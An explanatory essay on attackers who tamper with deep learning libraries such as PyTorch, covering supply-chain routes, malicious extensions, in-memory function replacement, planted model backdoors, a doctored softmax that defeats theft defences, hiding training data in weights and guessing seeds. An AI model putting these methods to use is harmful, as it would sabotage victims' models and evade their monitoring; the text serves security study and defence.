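# The threat model of an attacker who can modify a deep learning library

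## How a deep learning library works and how it reaches its users

A deep learning library is shared code that builds, trains, compiles and runs neural networks. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are the best known. A neural network is a long formula containing many numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting those numbers until the formula produces useful outputs. Few people write the code for this from scratch. Instead, they write a fairly short program that calls the library through its API (application programming interface), the functions and classes it offers to other programs.

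Anyone who can change the library can therefore change what happens inside other people's models without editing the code those people wrote. How much harm this allows depends on what the attacker wants, can do and knows, which security researchers describe in a threat model. The attacker here can modify a deep learning library's code or change what its functions do, and may also know the architecture (the arrangement of layers) and initial weights of the victim's network. A very small network is enough to show where the library's code is used.

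### One small network, start to finish

PyTorch's *Quickstart* is an official tutorial in which a network sorts 28×28 greyscale pictures of clothing into ten classes. That network has three layers of weights. Without the middle one it becomes a two-layer network that is easier to follow. An image turns into a list x of 784 pixel values, and the network computes

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

z = W₂h + b₂

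W₁ is a table of 512 × 784 weights, W₂ is a table of 10 × 512 weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of offsets. The operation max(0, ·) replaces every negative number with zero and is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The ten numbers in z are scores, one for each kind of clothing. The network has 407,050 adjustable numbers in total.

Those numbers need starting values, and setting them is called initialisation. The user writes only the layer sizes. In Debian's *linear.py*, a copy of PyTorch's source file for this kind of layer, the code that creates a layer ends by calling `reset_parameters`, which fills in random weights. According to PyTorch's documentation, the weights of the first layer here would fall between −1/28 and 1/28 by default. The weights are random because identical weights would receive identical corrections, and the 512 hidden units could never learn different things, as Prabhu,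 Gan and Ghodsi explain in *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of random numbers in machine learning.

Training then proceeds in steps, each on a small batch of images. The tutorial uses batches of 64 from a set of 60,000, so one pass through the data (an epoch) takes 938 steps. The library's `DataLoader` class selects the images. According to PyTorch's reference page for data loading, *torch.utils.data* (2025), a sampler produces the order of the images and shuffles it if the user asks. The main program can then pass the index numbers to helper processes, which fetch the images and run the transforms on them. A transform may simply convert a picture into an array of numbers. It may also augment the data by cropping, flipping or recolouring each picture at random, so that the network trains on more variety. The code for image transforms usually comes from torchvision, a separate package.

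The forward pass is the two lines of arithmetic above, which the library carries out for the whole batch at once. A loss function then condenses the network's errors into one number. The tutorial uses cross-entropy, which for one image of class y is

L = −log p_y, where p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

p_y is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly over the ten classes, so the loss should start near log 10, about 2.303. The first loss in the tutorial's output is 2.298.

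Next comes the backward pass, which works out how L would change if each weight moved a little. The user types one line for this. Behind that line is automatic differentiation: as PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* sets out, the library records a graph of the operations while they run and afterwards traces the graph backwards, applying the chain rule from calculus. For the example network and a single image, the result is

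δ₂ = p − e_y, ∂L/∂W₂ = δ₂hᵀ

δ₁ = (W₂ᵀδ₂) ⊙ 1[h > 0], ∂L/∂W₁ = δ₁xᵀ

Here e_y is a list with a one at the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The factor 1[h > 0] equals one for a hidden unit with a positive output and zero otherwise, so a unit that outputs zero gets no correction from that image. The library's users do not write these formulas and rarely have a reason to look at them.

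The optimiser, which is also library code, finishes the step by subtracting a small multiple of each gradient from the corresponding weight. In the tutorial, the update is W ← W − 0.001 · ∂L/∂W, with the gradient averaged over the batch. The tutorial's three-layer version labels 32.9% of the test images correctly after one epoch and 65.2% after five. The user mostly sees only these percentages and the falling loss.

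Saving the model writes its weights to a file under the names of their layers. The file in the tutorial does not contain the network's program, so anyone who loads it must first rebuild the network's structure from code and then copy the weights into it. Loading passes the weights through a library a second time, perhaps a different version on a different machine.

A user who wants more speed can add one more line, `torch.compile`. *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports average speedups of 2.27 times for inference and 1.41 times for training across more than 180 models on an NVIDIA A100 chip. A component named TorchDynamo hooks into the Python interpreter and rewrites the user's functions just before they run, pulling the mathematical operations out into a graph. Another component, TorchInductor, generates the code that finally runs from that graph, in C++ for ordinary processors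 and in a language named Triton for GPUs (graphics processors, the usual hardware for training). Errors have arisen during graph capture even without an attacker. An older tool, `torch.fx.symbolic_trace`, could turn a request for fresh random numbers into a constant, fixed at the value drawn during capture, and Ansel and colleagues warn that users may not notice such errors.

Inference is the use of the finished network. It needs only the forward pass, after which the program picks the class with the highest score. According to Hot Chips' *PyTorch 2.0* (2023), `torch.export` can produce a stand-alone file that runs without Python. Large language models usually run inside a separate serving program such as vLLM, which has its own developers and changes fast. Simpson (2026), in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, reports that vLLM has a new release every two weeks and that its developers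 recently removed an entire older execution engine, which was 37,000 lines of code.

### The layers under the API

The Python functions that a user calls are mostly thin wrappers around lower-level code. PyTorch's developers wrote most of the library in C++ for speed. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) describes a core named libtorch, which contains the tensors (arrays of numbers in any number of dimensions), the operators that work on them and the gradient formulas for most built-in functions.

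An operator such as matrix multiplication needs a separate implementation, or kernel, for each kind of hardware (Orenstein, 2026, *How Does the Dispatcher Work?*). The same line of Python runs one kernel on an ordinary processor and another on a GPU. PyTorch's dispatcher selects the kernel. For every operator, it keeps a table of function pointers, the addresses of pieces of code, with entries for different "dispatch keys", as PyTorch developer Edward Yang explains (ezyang, 2020). Some keys stand for hardware and others for services such as automatic differentiation. Changing an address in the table changes the computation wherever a program uses that operator on that hardware, without changing the program's own code.

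The table covers more than 3,500 built-in PyTorch operators, including variants, and PyTorch reserves one dispatch key so that makers of new chips can plug in their own kernels. Paszke and colleagues intended users to be able to replace any component of the library that did not suit them. Replacing a piece of PyTorch is therefore ordinary, documented practice, and a changed piece is not in itself a sign of anything wrong.

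Deep learning libraries get their random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), a fixed algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who has the seed and knows how the program uses the generator can recompute the sequence, and with it the initial weights and the order of the batches. Prabhu and colleagues traced where these numbers come from in the major libraries. PyTorch has its own generators, one for the processor and one for the GPU. TensorFlow and JAX rely on a compiler named XLA, which depends on another library, TSL. The machine learning package scikit-learn takes all its random numbers from NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical arrays. Prabhu and colleagues argue that this layering makes it hard to verify a source of randomness completely. This seems right, because a user who wanted to check would have to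 read the code of several projects and know which version of each was running.

### From source code to an installed package

PyTorch's source code is in a public repository on GitHub. Version 2.15, released on 28 October 2026, eight weeks after its predecessor, contained 3,117 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 583 contributors, or more than fifty commits a day (PyTorch, 2026). The release included a rewrite of the code through which NVIDIA GPUs exchange data during training. Programs that requested this component by its old name got the new implementation after the upgrade, without any edits. PyTorch announced this change and provided a switch for going back, but library tampering, which means changing what a library's functions compute while their names and usual behaviour stay the same, works through much the same mechanism as a routine upgrade.

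Before the code in the repository reaches users, automated build machines compile it into wheels, which are ready-to-install archives, with separate ones for different operating systems, Python versions and families of chip. For version 2.13, PyTorch (2026) stopped accepting new features on 5 June, scheduled a separate release branch for the following week and set the release for 8 July, with candidate builds on a test channel in between.

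The contents of a wheel depend on the build environment as well as on the source code, and outsiders maintain part of that environment. The PyTorch 2.13 release notes (carried by newreleases.io as *pypi torch 2.13.0*) describe a wheel for AMD's GPU software that worked on a system like the one that built it but failed to compile processor code on a plain system, apparently because it relied on something in the build image, the prepared software environment in which the build runs. PyTorch also stopped offering wheels for one experimental variant of Python because an outside project whose build images it uses had removed that variant.

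Most users install a deep learning library with pip, Python's standard installer, which downloads a wheel from a package registry, along with the wheel's dependencies and any packages those depend on. The usual registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index, but PyTorch also runs its own index. When version 2.14 added support for Python 3.15, PyTorch offered those wheels only on its own index (PyTorch, 2026). Having two indexes means that one name can lead to two different packages. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) recounts how attackers used this weakness against PyTorch's nightly builds in late 2022. PyTorch also had an official channel on Conda, another package system, until January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). Debian, a Linux distribution, packages PyTorch separately, so its users may receive the library from a different publisher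 than pip users do.

Since version 2.14 of PyTorch, an outside package can act as a plug-in that gives machines a new way to communicate during training. It registers through entry points, a Python mechanism that lets one installed package find another. Before version 2.14, the package's author had to patch PyTorch itself. Now the package's code can run during training without any change to PyTorch's own files.

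### Supply-chain attacks, backdoors and triggers

A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through something the victim installs or builds on. Prabhu and colleagues point out that whoever controls any step in the chain may be able to sabotage the software downstream. In their classification of attacks on randomness, the target may be the source of the seed, a dependency or the deep learning library itself. An attacker who controls the library has the most power, because they can change its higher-level functions as well as the random numbers. However, Prabhu and colleagues consider such attacks less covert than the others.

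Conventional attacks on software have goals such as stealing data or breaking into a company's network. Smith and Ingram see attackers shifting towards changing how AI systems behave, for instance by making them slower, less accurate or prone to false alarms. A model can also carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Their survey gives the example of a model that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when there is a yellow square on it. If f is a clean model, meaning one without a backdoor, and g is a model with one, then g(x) = f(x) for nearly all ordinary inputs x, but g gives the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains the trigger. A clothing classifier with a backdoor could therefore score as well on the test images as a clean one.

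The familiar way to plant a backdoor is to add doctored examples to the training data. An attacker who can modify the library doesn't need access to the stored dataset, because every image passes through library code on its way to the network. In the clothing example, the user chose the dataset, the layer sizes and a learning rate, and made a handful of calls. Packages supplied the starting weights, the order of the batches, the gradients and the code that ran on the chip. Hundreds of strangers wrote those packages, and automated systems built and delivered them.

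## What access to the library and its API means

Access to a deep learning library can mean anything from reading its code on GitHub to changing the package that users install. Security papers also use "API access" to mean sending inputs to a model that a company hosts and receiving its answers, which does not by itself let someone change a library such as PyTorch. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this "query access" in its classification of attacks on machine learning. It lists "source code control" separately, for an attacker who can modify the algorithm's code, such as its random number generator or a third-party library.

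### Degrees of access

**Reading the source** does not by itself give an attacker power over anyone's model. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX are open source, so anyone can read the default settings, the formula for the initial weights and the places where outside code can attach. The source doesn't reveal a particular victim's weights, architecture or data, as Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *(A)iSpy*, a study of malicious extensions. Reading it still matters because the stronger attacks depend on knowing how the victim's system works.

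**Calling the API** means writing a program that uses the library's functions in the ordinary way. This is harmless on the attacker's own computer but dangerous when a victim runs the program, for instance a training script from a public repository. The script can read the training data and the weights. It can also use PyTorch's hooks, which are documented places for a program to attach its own functions, to alter gradients during the backward pass. The attack affects only the runs that use the script. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) considers an attacker who publishes training code with a modified loss function and model structure. People with little expertise then run the code on their own data, and the resulting model makes it easier to infer whose records were in that data.

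**Registering an extension** lets the attacker's code run inside the library. An extension is a package that the library loads through an official interface, usually to support a new chip or to make models run faster. According to Rahaman and colleagues, a malicious extension has no information about its victim until it is registered. From then on, its code can read the number and size of the layers within its reach, the current batch with its labels, the outputs of intermediate layers and the gradients. It can also change many of these values while the model is training or running. It can read the dataset only one batch at a time, as each batch passes through memory.

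**Replacing functions at import or run time** requires no official interface. All the Python packages in a program share the same memory, so any imported package can change the functions and variables of every other package, as Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz explain in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025). Their harmless demonstration sets PyTorch's stored value of π to 3.0, and the rest of the program then uses the wrong value, regardless of import order. A function in the malicious package can also access its caller's local variables, even those the caller did not pass to it.

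Such a change lasts until the program ends. It leaves PyTorch's files on disk as published, so comparing them with the official release does not reveal it. Checking from inside the program is unreliable too, since the malicious package can overwrite the checking function and its reference values. The attacker also needs no access to the PyTorch project. Gao and colleagues counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for transformers, Hugging Face's popular package for language models, against 14 for requests, a common package for web traffic. Any of the 305 could make such a change in a program that imports it.

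**Changing the released source or binary** reaches the most people and can alter any part of the library, including the compiled kernels. *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, maps the places where an attacker could do this, including the source repository, the build process, the upload of the finished package, the package registry and the library's dependencies. Anyone who reads the code can see a change to the repository, but a change made during the build appears only in the finished wheel.

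An attacker who can modify the library acts before the victim installs it, and must write code that will work on models and data they have never seen. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) call such an attacker blind in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. The attacker in their paper changes only the code that computes the loss. This attacker knows the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data, but doesn't see the dataset, the training run or the finished model.

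A blind attacker cannot observe training, though their code runs in the middle of it and handles every batch. An observing attacker's code reads the live state of training or inference, such as gradients and step counts, and acts on it. The distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack code also computes gradients to balance its two aims during training.

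### What extensions reach in three runtimes

How much an extension can observe depends on the software that loads it. Rahaman and colleagues compare PyTorch with Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and NVIDIA's TensorRT, two inference engines. ONNX Runtime formerly also supported training.

| Runtime | How outside code attaches | What it reaches | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime, training version | As a graph optimiser, which rewrites the model's operations to make them faster | Gradients and weights across the model, to read and to write | Between the backward pass and the weight update |
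| PyTorch | Through hooks on particular tensors or layers | The values at those places, including gradients | During the forward and backward passes |
| TensorRT | As a plug-in that supplies one operator | The inputs which that operator declares | During inference |

ONNX Runtime lets a registered extension see the most tensors, because its training version makes the gradients named outputs of the computation graph, where the extension can find them. PyTorch has no equivalent interface that lets an extension see every tensor at once.

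Microsoft no longer publishes the training version of ONNX Runtime, which has the widest interface in this comparison. According to the release notes for *ONNX Runtime v1.20.0*, the last training version was 1.19.2, the one on which Rahaman and colleagues built their attack. They expect, plausibly, that other runtimes will widen their interfaces as makers of new chips ask for closer access to memory.

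The limits in the table also apply only to code written to follow them. A Python plug-in for PyTorch runs in the same memory as the rest of the program and could replace functions as Gao and colleagues describe. The (A)iSpy extension is designed to use only the official interface so that it looks normal. A narrow interface therefore restricts benign extensions more than malicious ones, unless the runtime also runs extensions in a separate process.

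### An exact definition of tampering

The definition of library tampering rests on a function's "usual behaviour", which needs an exact meaning. Let f be a library function and let T be the set of inputs on which users are likely to test it. An attacker tampers with f by putting another function f′ in its place, under the same name, such that

f′(x) = f(x) for every x in T

f′(x) ≠ f(x) for some x outside T

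f′(x) only has to equal f(x) up to rounding error. If the results of f are random, or so large that nobody compares them number by number, f′ only has to pass every check that people actually run. For each such check q, such as whether the output has the right shape, q(f′(x)) = q(f(x)), even if the outputs differ.

Gao and colleagues give an example in which the attacker replaces softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Some defences against model theft look for queries on which the two most likely classes are nearly tied, because thieves send many of these. The replacement softmax divides every probability except the highest by a constant and adds the remainder to the highest. With a constant of 10, the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 become 0.94, 0.035 and 0.025. They still add up to one and the predicted class is the same, so a test of the model's accuracy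 gives the same result. The gap between the top two classes grows from 0.05 to 0.905, so the defence no longer detects the near-tie. Anyone who compared the output with the textbook formula would find the change immediately.

The definition therefore depends on which tests users run. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular PyTorch projects (fairseq, transformers and fast.ai) checked the shape of the loss but not its value, so a wrong value with the right shape would have passed. Testing values is hard because results on GPUs vary with the hardware and with randomness in the operating system. Still, each new test enlarges T and rules out some versions of f′.

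### How tampering differs from neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks can leave a victim with the same backdoored model. One of them, data poisoning, uses doctored training examples and leaves the library unmodified. It fails if the attacker cannot tamper with the data, for instance because the company collects it from its own secured cameras. Library tampering can still work in that case.

A downloaded model may already have a backdoor in its weights. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) warns that such a backdoor can survive when the victim retrains the model for a new task. Training a new model from scratch on clean data removes the backdoor, but if the attacker has modified the library used for training, the library will insert it again.

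When a victim outsources training, a dishonest contractor controls the whole process and can look at the data, train the model several times and adjust the attack until it works. A blind attacker cannot measure how well models trained with their code perform, or correct a bad setting once the code is released. NIST links the two situations, saying that backdoors through source code control are possible "particularly when training is outsourced". This is reasonable, since a contractor may well alter the code, but a tampered library also reaches people who train everything themselves.

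An attacker who controls the whole machine can do more than one who only has access to a library. Li and colleagues describe an attack that finds a model's weights in the memory of a running program and overwrites them. One way to gain the access this requires is through a malicious kernel module, which is code that runs inside the operating system. An attacker with that access can also read other users' files and switch off security software. Library code normally has only the permissions of the person who runs it.

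### Hard cases

PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can include function calls, so loading a model file can run an attacker's code. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined this danger in models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Loading a malicious file is not in itself library tampering, because the library's functions still compute what they always did. If the file's code then replaces a PyTorch function in memory, that replacement is library tampering, delivered by the file.

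PyTorch restricted this route in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Its loading function, `torch.load`, now accepts only weights and a short list of approved object types by default, although users can turn the restriction off. The restriction does not stop someone who has already changed the library, since they could change `torch.load` as well. It also does not cover models that come with their own program. Gao and colleagues point to a Hugging Face setting named `trust_remote_code`, which lets the loader download and run such a program, and which developers often set permanently to "true".

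**A changed default learning rate.** The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, found that lowering it from the usual 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ slowed training and made the networks less accurate. An attacker could make this lower rate the library's default. Users who set the learning rate explicitly, as in the clothing example, would be unaffected. Everyone else would get a rate a thousand times too small, which they could discover by printing the optimiser's settings. This is sabotage through the library, but it fits the definition of tampering poorly, whereas a smaller change that didn't show in the printed settings would fit it well.

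**A malicious pull request.** A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. An attacker who submits one is trying to gain access, and normally succeeds only if the maintainers accept it. The change then affects people who build the library from source and, after the next release, everyone who upgrades. However, if the project's build machines automatically run code from unapproved pull requests, the attacker may get into the build system without any reviewer's consent.

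Rahaman and colleagues imagine a lookalike plug-in, a package with a name such as onnx-accelerator that users install hoping for faster training. It leaves the original library's files alone and registers through the same interface as legitimate accelerators. The package still counts as tampering if it changes what calls to the library compute, because a plug-in is part of the code that carries out those calls. A lookalike package that only steals passwords is ordinary malware because it doesn't change those computations.

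### Whether running code is already everything

There is a serious objection to treating any of this as a separate threat:

1. An attacker who changes the library can run code of their choice in the victim's program.
2. That code can read whatever the user can read, including data, weights and stored passwords. It can also change the user's files and send data over the network.
3. The attacker can therefore reach any goal by these ordinary means.
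4. Ordinary means are simpler and more reliable than interfering with the mathematics of training.

If all this is true, subtle tampering adds nothing, and defenders should simply concentrate on keeping hostile code out.

Researchers who design subtle attacks accept much of the argument. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, concede that an attacker whose code could reach the network would simply send the data out. Rahaman and colleagues accept that a malicious extension could open network connections or start other programs. The objection is a particular problem for Grosse and colleagues, who suggest that an attacker might gain access to the library by infecting the victim's computer through a malicious web page. An attacker who had done that could take the victim's files, and would need a specific reason to rearrange a neural network's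 initial weights instead.

A malicious library can leak training data even when the training machine is isolated from the network. Song and colleagues assume that the code cannot communicate with anyone while it runs and that the victim erases the machine's state afterwards, so only the trained model leaves. The code hides training data in the model, and the attacker recovers it later from the published weights or by sending queries. In one of their experiments, a text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents without losing accuracy. Algorithmia, a marketplace for algorithms, already offered this kind of isolation at the time, letting customers run other people's programs without internet access. The attacker does eventually need access to the model, so a company that trains offline and never lets outsiders use the result has little to fear from this kind of leak, though it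 could still end up with a sabotaged model.

Monitoring weakens the claim that ordinary means are more reliable. Gao and colleagues assume a victim who watches for suspicious system calls (requests that a program makes to the operating system) and unexpected network traffic. Their attacks need neither, since they only change variables inside the program. Rahaman and colleagues also have their extension avoid network connections, because a single alarm could end an attack meant to last for months. Reading and multiplying tensors raises no such alarm, because legitimate extensions do it constantly. An attacker gains less from being discreet when the victim has little or no monitoring, as may be the case on a student's laptop.

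Some effects also outlast the malicious library. Changes to the weights are stored in the saved model, so a victim who deletes the malicious package, reinstalls everything and changes every password may still deploy a model with a backdoor. The altered softmax, by contrast, is gone once the program restarts without the package.

Code with access to the user's files can overwrite the saved weights, but the attacker first needs replacement weights that do the victim's task well and misbehave only on the trigger. The attacker may never have seen the task's data. The victim's own training run is by far the most convenient place to produce such weights, because it already has the data, the architecture and the computing power. An attacker who can run code there can tamper with the training to produce them.

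The weakest premise is that ordinary means will work for any goal. They work very well for theft and destruction, but an attacker who wants a company to rely on a faulty model needs the company to remain satisfied with it, and obvious malware would give the company a reason to start again. Grosse and colleagues similarly note that their attack on initial weights does no harm if the victim spots it.

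## What the attacker knows: architecture, initial weights and seeds

How well an attacker can sabotage a model unnoticed depends on what the attacker can find out in advance, what the modified library can read while it runs, and what information the attacker gets back afterwards.

### Before, during and after the run

The attacker knows the library's public source code and, before release, also has a fair idea of which architectures people use, because only a few models are popular. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, counted only seven distinct models behind the 50 most-liked uploads on the image-sharing site CivitAI in August 2025.

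Once the victim's program starts, the architecture is visible to the library, because the program must pass it the layer sizes to create the layers. In *Adversarial Initialization*, the first version of their paper on initial weights, Grosse, Trost and colleagues point out that an altered library can also observe the learning rate and whether the network uses convolutions (layers that slide small filters across an image). An extension like the one Rahaman and colleagues built can also read step counts, batch numbers and epoch boundaries, so its behaviour can depend on how far training has progressed.

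A blind attacker never sees the data or the finished model, and may not know whether anyone ran the code. Rahaman and colleagues address this by pairing the extension with a partner outside the victim's company. The attacker builds a secret into the extension and shares it with the partner. The extension then hides the victim's training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, either in the model's weights or in its answers to particular questions. To extract them, the partner needs only the published model or ordinary access to it.

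### What the initialisation rules give away

Two common recipes for initial weights are Xavier initialisation (also named Glorot) and Kaiming initialisation (also named He). For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, Prabhu and colleagues list them as follows:

Xavier, uniform: w is equally likely to be anywhere between −√(6/(n_in + n_out)) and +√(6/(n_in + n_out))

Xavier, normal: w has mean 0 and standard deviation √(2/(n_in + n_out))

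Kaiming, normal: w has mean 0 and standard deviation √(2/n_in)

Both recipes aim to stop signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through many layers. Suppose a hidden unit adds up n_in inputs, each multiplied by an independent weight with mean 0 and variance σ². The average square of the sum is n_in σ² times the average square of an input. ReLU then sets about half of the results to zero, which halves the average square. To keep the signal at the same size, n_in σ²/2 must equal 1, so σ = √(2/n_in), which is the Kaiming rule. Xavier's rule leaves out the correction for ReLU and compromises between a variance of 1/n_in, which suits the forward pass, and 1/n_out, which suits the backward pass.

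In the clothing classifier from earlier, the first layer has 784 inputs and 512 outputs. Xavier's uniform rule would draw its weights between −0.068 and 0.068, and Kaiming's rule would give them a standard deviation of about 0.051. PyTorch's default range of ±1/28, or about ±0.036, is narrower.

Anyone who knows the layer sizes and the rule therefore knows the distribution of the weights. They can't predict the value of any particular weight, but they can predict properties of the weights as a group. For example, each of the first layer's 401,408 weights is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of negative ones will almost certainly be within a thousand of 200,704. The attack by Grosse and colleagues, which rearranges the weights so that many units always output zero, needs little more than this. It works less well on small networks, such as one for a credit dataset with 14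 features, because a few dozen weights may happen to be unevenly split between negative and positive.

### From a seed to the weights

A seed reveals far more. A PRNG keeps an internal state s, which it updates by a fixed rule F, and it produces each output u by another fixed rule G:

s₀ = seed, sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ), uₜ = G(sₜ)

F and G are in the public source code. If each u is a number between 0 and 1, the library can turn it into a weight between −a and a by computing w = a(2u − 1). This calculation doesn't depend on the training data. In the clothing classifier, the first 401,408 outputs fill W₁, the next 512 fill b₁, and so on until all 407,050 parameters have values. Someone who runs the same code with the same seed gets the same initial weights.

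The generator then continues from where it stopped. Its next outputs determine how the library shuffles the 60,000 images, and so which images go into each batch. The library may use one of those outputs to seed a second generator for the shuffling, but an attacker can recompute the second generator's outputs too. If the network has dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, the library switches off a unit whenever its u falls below a set threshold. The dropout mask, which is the pattern of units switched off, therefore also follows from the seed, as Prabhu and colleagues note.

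Besides the seed, the attacker needs to know whether the random numbers are generated on a CPU or a GPU, because PyTorch uses different algorithms on each and the same seed gives different numbers. The attacker also needs to know the order of the calls, because drawing one extra random number before creating the network shifts every draw after it. To recompute the shuffle, the attacker must know how many images there are. The result is a list of index numbers, from which the attacker can learn that image 41,207 comes third but not what is in the picture.

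A seed also doesn't determine the finished model exactly, even for someone who has all the data. Grosse and colleagues reused the same 50 seeds throughout their experiments, but warn that accuracy could still differ by up to 2% between seemingly identical set-ups because GPUs do many calculations in parallel.

An attacker can learn the initial weights without knowing the seed or the initialization rule. Malicious code can read the weights from memory. An outsider can download them if the victim starts from a public model and trains it further (fine-tuning), which is how many people now build language models.

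### Where the seeds come from

If the user doesn't choose a seed, the library usually has to find one. Prabhu and colleagues examined how the main libraries do this and found no common practice.

| Library | Usual generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on processors, Philox on GPUs | Randomness from the operating system, with an exception for Windows |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Randomness from the operating system |
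| JAX | ThreeFry | None: the user must supply one |
| Keras | That of the library underneath | The fixed string "global_seed" |
| tf.keras, the TensorFlow version of Keras | That of TensorFlow | A random whole number from 1 to 10⁹ |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Randomness from the operating system |
| TensorFlow Federated, for privacy noise | That of TensorFlow | The system time |

Operating systems collect randomness from physical events such as the timing of keystrokes, and an outsider has no realistic way to guess it. The other sources are weaker. If Keras really starts from a fixed string, everyone who keeps the default has the same seed. tf.keras has a billion possible seeds, or about 30 bits. JAX users choose their own seeds, and an attacker can easily guess a choice like 0 or 42.

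The exception for Windows, where PyTorch uses the system clock, probably applies to 64-bit versions too, not only to 32-bit ones as the survey states. Debian's copy of *GeneratorImpl.cpp*, the PyTorch source file that produces these seeds, reads the clock whenever the compiler defines `_WIN32`. Despite the name, compilers also define `_WIN32` on 64-bit Windows.

None of the generators in the table is cryptographically secure. A generator is secure in this sense if no efficient test can tell its output from true randomness. The lack of security hardly matters for initial weights, but it does for differential privacy, which adds random noise to a computation so that the result reveals little about any one person's data. An attacker who can work out the noise can subtract it. Opacus, a differential privacy library for PyTorch, offers a secure generator but doesn't use it by default because it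 is slower. The package that supplies it has had no update since 2021, and Prabhu and colleagues found that it needs changes to work with current versions of Opacus and PyTorch.

### Guessing a seed

Prabhu and colleagues use TensorFlow Federated, a library for federated learning, to show that a clock is a weak seed. In federated learning, people train a shared model on their own devices and send only updates to a central server. The server adds noise to the combined update before sending it out. It seeds the noise with its clock and changes the seed by a predictable amount each round.

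Suppose a malicious participant can estimate when the server started to within a window of ten seconds. If the clock has a precision of one microsecond, the number of possible seeds is

10 s ÷ 1 µs = 10,000,000 ≈ 2^23.3

That is about 23 bits. The participant can try all ten million on their own computer without contacting the server again. Recognising the right one should not be difficult. If the published update is g + n(s), where g is the true update and n(s) is the noise from seed s, then subtracting the noise from a guessed seed s′ leaves

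g + n(s) − n(s′)

A correct guess leaves only g, while a wrong one leaves noise with twice the original variance, and the attacker can check again in the next round. A less precise estimate of the starting time wouldn't protect the server, because even a window of a whole day gives only about 36 bits.

This attack works on an unmodified library if the seed is badly chosen. Mächtle and colleagues carried out a similar search on real images. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, leaving traces of the noise in the result. They generated the starting noise for every candidate seed and picked the one that best matched the traces in the image. One official implementation used only 100,000 seeds, and they recovered the right one for all 1,000 test images, in about 85 seconds each.

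Mächtle and colleagues also found that PyTorch's CPU random number generator uses only the lower 32 bits of a seed, so a 64-bit seed is no harder to guess than a 32-bit one. They estimate that an attacker can recover about 95% of the seeds behind images on CivitAI at 140 minutes per seed, or roughly half a million candidates per second. At that speed, checking the ten million candidates in the TensorFlow Federated example would take 20 seconds, although noise for a large model takes longer to generate than noise for one image.

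These are seeds for making pictures with a finished model, and the attacker must know which model made the picture. Recovering a training seed from a trained network is harder because training moves the weights away from their starting values, though it does not erase those values completely. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) shows that a language model's initial weights bias it toward certain tokens (pieces of text), and that these biases remain detectable throughout later training. The correlation between related models is weak but higher than between unrelated ones. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models trained on identical data with different seeds produce distinguishable text, though the influence of the initial weights fades during training. An attacker might use such traces to test candidate seeds against a published model, but would have to generate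 a new set of initial weights for each candidate. Generating four billion sets for a large language model would take a great deal of computation.

### What initial weights are worth in a privacy attack

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that knowing the initial weights helps an attacker. The paper considers an attacker who tries to reconstruct one training image from a trained model and knows every other training image, the training algorithm and the final weights. This is deliberately unrealistic, because a defence that stops such an attacker will also stop weaker ones.

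For simple models such as logistic regression, the initial weights make no difference. Training has a single best solution, at which the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. If c is the loss, θ the final weights and z the missing example, then

∇c(z, θ) = −Σ ∇c(z′, θ), summed over the known examples z′

The attacker can calculate the right-hand side and solve for z. Neural networks have many possible solutions, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. Balle and colleagues therefore had the attacker train thousands of "shadow" models, each with a different image in place of the missing one. The attacker then trained a second neural network to predict the missing image from a model's weights.

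When the attacker knew the initial weights, the average squared error per pixel was 0.0089 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.0049 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). When the attacker did not know them, the errors rose to 0.0695 and 0.0931. The attacker would have done better if they had happened to pick the most similar image they already had, for which Balle and colleagues calculated errors of 0.0232 and 0.0291.

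A much larger attack on MNIST used five million shadow models, with 500 initialisations for each of 10,000 candidate images, but did not improve the result. A plausible explanation is that one image changes the final weights far less than a new initialisation does, so the variation between initialisations hides the image's effect.

The order of the batches mattered less. If the attacker knew the shuffling seed, the attack succeeded even with small batches. Without the seed, the attack could still succeed when the learning rate was low, but a higher rate made it much harder. This fits the same explanation, since larger steps let small differences in order lead to different solutions.

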